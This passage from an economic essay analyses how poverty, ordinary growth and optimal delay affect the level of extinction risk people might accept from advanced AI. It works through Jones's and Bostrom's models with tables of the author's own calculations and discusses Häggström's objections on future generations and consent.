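The obvious reply is that rich countries have had decades to make such transfers and haven't. Official aid was around 0.5% of donors' income in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer, and several of the largest donors have cut their aid budgets since 2024. A planner has to choose among the available options. If those are a risky AI and continued poverty, a better policy that no government will adopt doesn't help the person on $800.

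This is a good reply for someone who doesn't control rich countries' budgets, such as a health minister in Malawi. It is much weaker when a rich country's government uses it, because that government decides both how much aid to give and whether to allow the AI. The government would be exposing poor people to a danger on the grounds that they need money it could have given them.

The same problem arises if rich countries could share the gains from AI but don't. Suppose that in the five-person world the AI adds $4,000 a year to the rich person's consumption and nothing to anyone else's. These are the planner's limits if the rich person passes on part of that gain (own calculations, with log utility):

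| Share of the gain given to the four poor people | Each poor person receives | Planner's limit on annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | $100 | 0.9% |
| 25% | $250 | 1.6% |
| 40% | $400 | 2.2% |

At an annual risk of 1.2%, the rich person wants to run the AI, and each of the four poor people would need about $177 a year to accept it. Paying all four would take 18% of the rich person's gain and leave everyone better off (own calculation). The AI would therefore pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, which economists often use and which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But if the rich person keeps everything, the four poor people face a chance of death for no benefit. The planner should therefore evaluate the AI using the division of gains that is likely to happen, even if a better one is possible.

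In a 2026 WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Levy put this worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Levy argued that the United States already denies services to the poor and rewards the rich, so it wouldn't share the abundance from AI either. Bostrom answered, "You might be right." He added that *Deep Utopia*, his book about life after a successful transition to advanced AI, starts from the assumption that everything goes extremely well.

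If AI made donor countries ten times richer, they could end extreme poverty without giving a larger share of their income. If they still gave only 0.33% of it, aid would be about $2.1 trillion a year, or $2,600 for every person now in extreme poverty (own calculation). But tenfold growth would take 23 years at 10% a year, and ending extreme poverty today would cost donor countries well under 1% of their income.

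### Growth without AI

Poor countries may also get richer by themselves, which reduces what AI can add. Jones's model of permanent adoption shows this most clearly in the extreme case where AI brings infinite consumption at once. The Jones formula for the highest acceptable one-off risk is

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where v is the value of a year of life today, g₀ is the growth rate without AI, and r is the effective discount rate, which Jones sets at 2%. The first fraction is the gap between a person's present utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. For someone on $8,000 with a γ of 2, utility is 2 and the ceiling is 7, so the gap is five-sevenths, or 71%. Ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway. The second fraction is the part that it leaves for AI to close, after discounting. It is one-half if ordinary growth is 2% a year and one-third if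 it is 4%.

The table gives the cutoffs for several values of v (own calculations, with γ = 2):

| Growth without AI | v = 0.4 (Jones's formula at $8,000) | v = 2 (Coefficient Giving) | v = 4.6 (survey in Ghana and Kenya) | v = 6 (average American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 33% | 18% | 14% |
| 2% a year | 36% | 17% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| 4% a year | 24% | 11% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

With the survey's v, a poor person whose country grows at 4% should accept less risk than an American whose country grows at 2%. With the v of 0.4 from Jones's formula, the poor person would still accept over three times as much risk as the American, but that v is implausibly low.

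Log utility has no ceiling, so the comparison needs a finite growth rate. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, someone on $4,000 would accept a one-off risk of 46% when ordinary growth is 2%, but only 34% when it is 4%. The average American would accept 36% (own calculations), so two extra percentage points of ordinary growth for the poorer person are enough to eliminate the difference.

Ordinary growth matters for the decision to run an AI for a limited time too. Jones's first model assumes that consumption stays constant without AI. If it would have grown anyway, AI adds only the difference between the two growth rates, and extinction also destroys the growth that was coming. Under log utility, the break-even annual risk becomes (g − g₀)/(v + g₀/r). These are the results when AI raises total growth to 10% (own calculations):

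| Consumption per year | No growth without AI | 2% a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $4,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| $800 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Ordinary growth makes Americans more cautious as well. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, they would run the AI for 10 years instead of 40 if their economy would otherwise grow at 2% (own calculation).

Actual growth differs greatly between the two poorest regions. Output per person in South Asia has grown by roughly 4% to 5% a year over the past decade or so, fast enough to double in about 16 years. In sub-Saharan Africa, where most people in extreme poverty live, it has barely risen since the mid-2010s. Someone living on $800 a year could therefore have a break-even risk of about 1.5% in South Asia but nearly 5% in sub-Saharan Africa. Ordinary growth is a convincing alternative to AI in India or Bangladesh,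 but so far it has been a poor one in much of Africa.

These calculations assume that ordinary growth continues at the same rate forever, which is too optimistic for countries that are catching up. A country at a tenth of the American level that grew two percentage points a year faster than the United States would catch up after 115 years (own calculation), and its growth would probably slow long before that. Discounting makes this less important because it puts most of the weight on the next few decades.

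A poor country may also be unable to stay on its old growth path if AI elsewhere takes over the work it hoped to export. Preserving that path would require other countries to hold back on AI too.

### Waiting for a safer AI

Jones ends *The A.I. Dilemma* by noting that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. A delay makes people wait longer for the benefits, and some will die before receiving them.

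In a simple extension of Jones's second model, poverty shortens the best delay before adopting AI. Suppose adopting AI now carries a 20% chance of extinction and safety research lowers this chance by a tenth each year. With log utility and Jones's growth and discount rates, the average American should wait about 12 years, someone on $4,000 about nine and a half, and someone on $800 about seven and a half. The person on $4,000 should also wait about 12 years if their country would grow at 4% without AI (own calculations).

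Under log utility, poor people should wait less only because they have less to lose from extinction in the formula, so a safer AI benefits them less. Delay itself harms a poor person more than a rich one only if γ is above 1.

Bostrom considers a different benefit, much longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen people's expected lives at any extinction risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

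In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually a few years at most if safety improves over time, but it can be decades if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He expects safety to improve fastest just after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. He therefore favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

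Bostrom argues that this delay should be even shorter if the planner gives extra weight to the worst-off, including people who are old, sick, poor, downtrodden or miserable. He reasons that they have less to lose and more to gain, and that the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. He doesn't calculate how much shorter the delay should be.

Poverty matters in Bostrom's argument because a poor person's life could improve more and because poor people tend to die sooner. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who have more time to wait. He replies that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The poorer countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years but don't close it.

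His formulas can be used to compare the effects of poverty with those of age and illness. The table assumes an initial extinction risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and a 3% discount rate. The first row is a case from Bostrom's paper, and the others are own calculations with illustrative values:

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | How many times better life would become | Best delay |
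|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40 | 2 | 6.7 years |
| Poor person | 40 | 10 | 4.1 years |
| Poor person with a shorter life | 30 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| Old or seriously ill person | 10 | 2 | 3 months |

Age and illness affect the best delay far more than poverty does. For a poor person with 40 years left to live, the best delay would be 3.6 years even if the launch made their life infinitely better (own calculation). Once a launch is expected to add more than a thousand years of life, it is so valuable to everyone that present living standards hardly matter. Bostrom's case for hurrying is therefore mainly about people who will die soon, many of whom live in rich countries.

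It also assumes that poor people get the longer lives. Bostrom notes that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. If the treatments reached the poor person in the second row ten years late, the best delay would rise only from 4.1 to 4.5 years (own calculation). If the treatments never arrived, and AI brought that person no other benefit, he or she would have no reason to accept any risk.

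Poor people could gain some of the extra years without superintelligence. People in rich countries live longer partly because they have medicines, clean water and health care that many poor people lack, and Coefficient Giving looks for health programmes that save a year of healthy life for about $100. Only a limited amount could be spent at that price. If better health care raised the poor person's remaining life from 30 years to 50, the best delay in Bostrom's model would rise from 3.2 to 4.8 years (own calculation).

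### Objections to Bostrom's argument for hurrying

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, a loss that Bostrom's earlier work helped make central to debates about existential risk. Häggström accepts that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but still holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, since policymakers might act on it.

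In an opening note to his online version of the paper, Bostrom says that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall. He had planned to include an analysis that counts future generations but left it out because the paper was already long. When Levy raised the same objection, Bostrom said he had long been concerned about future generations but was asking here what would be best for people alive now, including "the people in Bangladesh".

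That defends using the paper as one part of a larger argument, but not using it alone to set policy. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures well-being when he should ask what people want. He suspects most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, and many care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does argue that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly balances young people's wish to save their parents and grandparents. But he considers only concern for people already alive, so he leaves out a parent's hope for grandchildren who haven't been born.

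This objection is weaker against Jones's approach, which starts from people's own choices about money and danger. But those choices involve only ordinary risks of death.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. About 65% of people live in low- and middle-income countries other than China (own calculation from Latham-Proença's figures), so poor countries would have a decisive say in such a vote. If Jones's formula describes their preferences correctly, they might approve an AI that most Americans would reject.

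Even a clear majority vote for a dangerous AI wouldn't fully answer the argument about transfers. People who vote for it because they see no other way out of poverty have consented, but rich countries helped create the choice they faced.

Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could shift the work to less careful countries, cause a recession or become a permanent ban. Such a ban would be worst for people whose economies aren't growing and who receive little aid.

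Rich countries could reduce the conflict by paying poor people to wait. With AI growth of 10% a year and ordinary growth of 2%, each year of delay would cost the person on $800 about 8% of consumption, or $64 a year at first. Covering that loss for everyone in extreme poverty would initially cost about $52 billion a year for each year of delay, a quarter of official aid in 2024, and this would rise as the missed growth compounded (own calculations). Governments that have refused larger transfers might refuse this one too, but the delay would also make their own citizens safer.
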